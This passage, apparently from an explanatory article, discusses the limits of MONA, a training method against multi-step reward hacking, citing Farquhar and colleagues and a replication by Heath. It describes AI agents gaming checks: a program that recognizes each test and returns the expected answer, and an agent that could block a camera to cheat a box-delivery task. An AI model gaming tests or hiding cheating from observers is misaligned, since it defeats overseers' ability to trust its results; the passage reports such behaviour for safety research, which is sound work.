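MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step the largest that an overseer can evaluate accurately, and argue that single-step hacks are often easier to detect. They also don't guarantee that MONA prevents longer hacks. An agent may take the first step of a hack because that step earns reward by itself, or because the agent acquired goals elsewhere in its training.

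The method can also prevent good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of Move 37, which experts at first took for a mistake. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it, so a MONA agent would have had trouble learning it. In theory, a perfect forecast would avoid this loss, because it leads to the best possible policy. With a forecast based on an expert's own results, the agent does at least as well on the task reward as it would by copying the expert. For the systems of 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought the drawbacks probably outweighed the benefits, and recommended more monitoring first. They proposed MONA for later systems whose plans people can't reliably check.

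Heath tested approval from a trained model instead of a perfect forecast. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely each move was to belong to honest play and to cheating, and the agent's reward was the difference between the estimates. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it delivered one box as intended only 11.9% of the time. Training runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath repeated few of them. An agent that usually fails has little opportunity to cheat, so longer training could make this one more useful or less honest.
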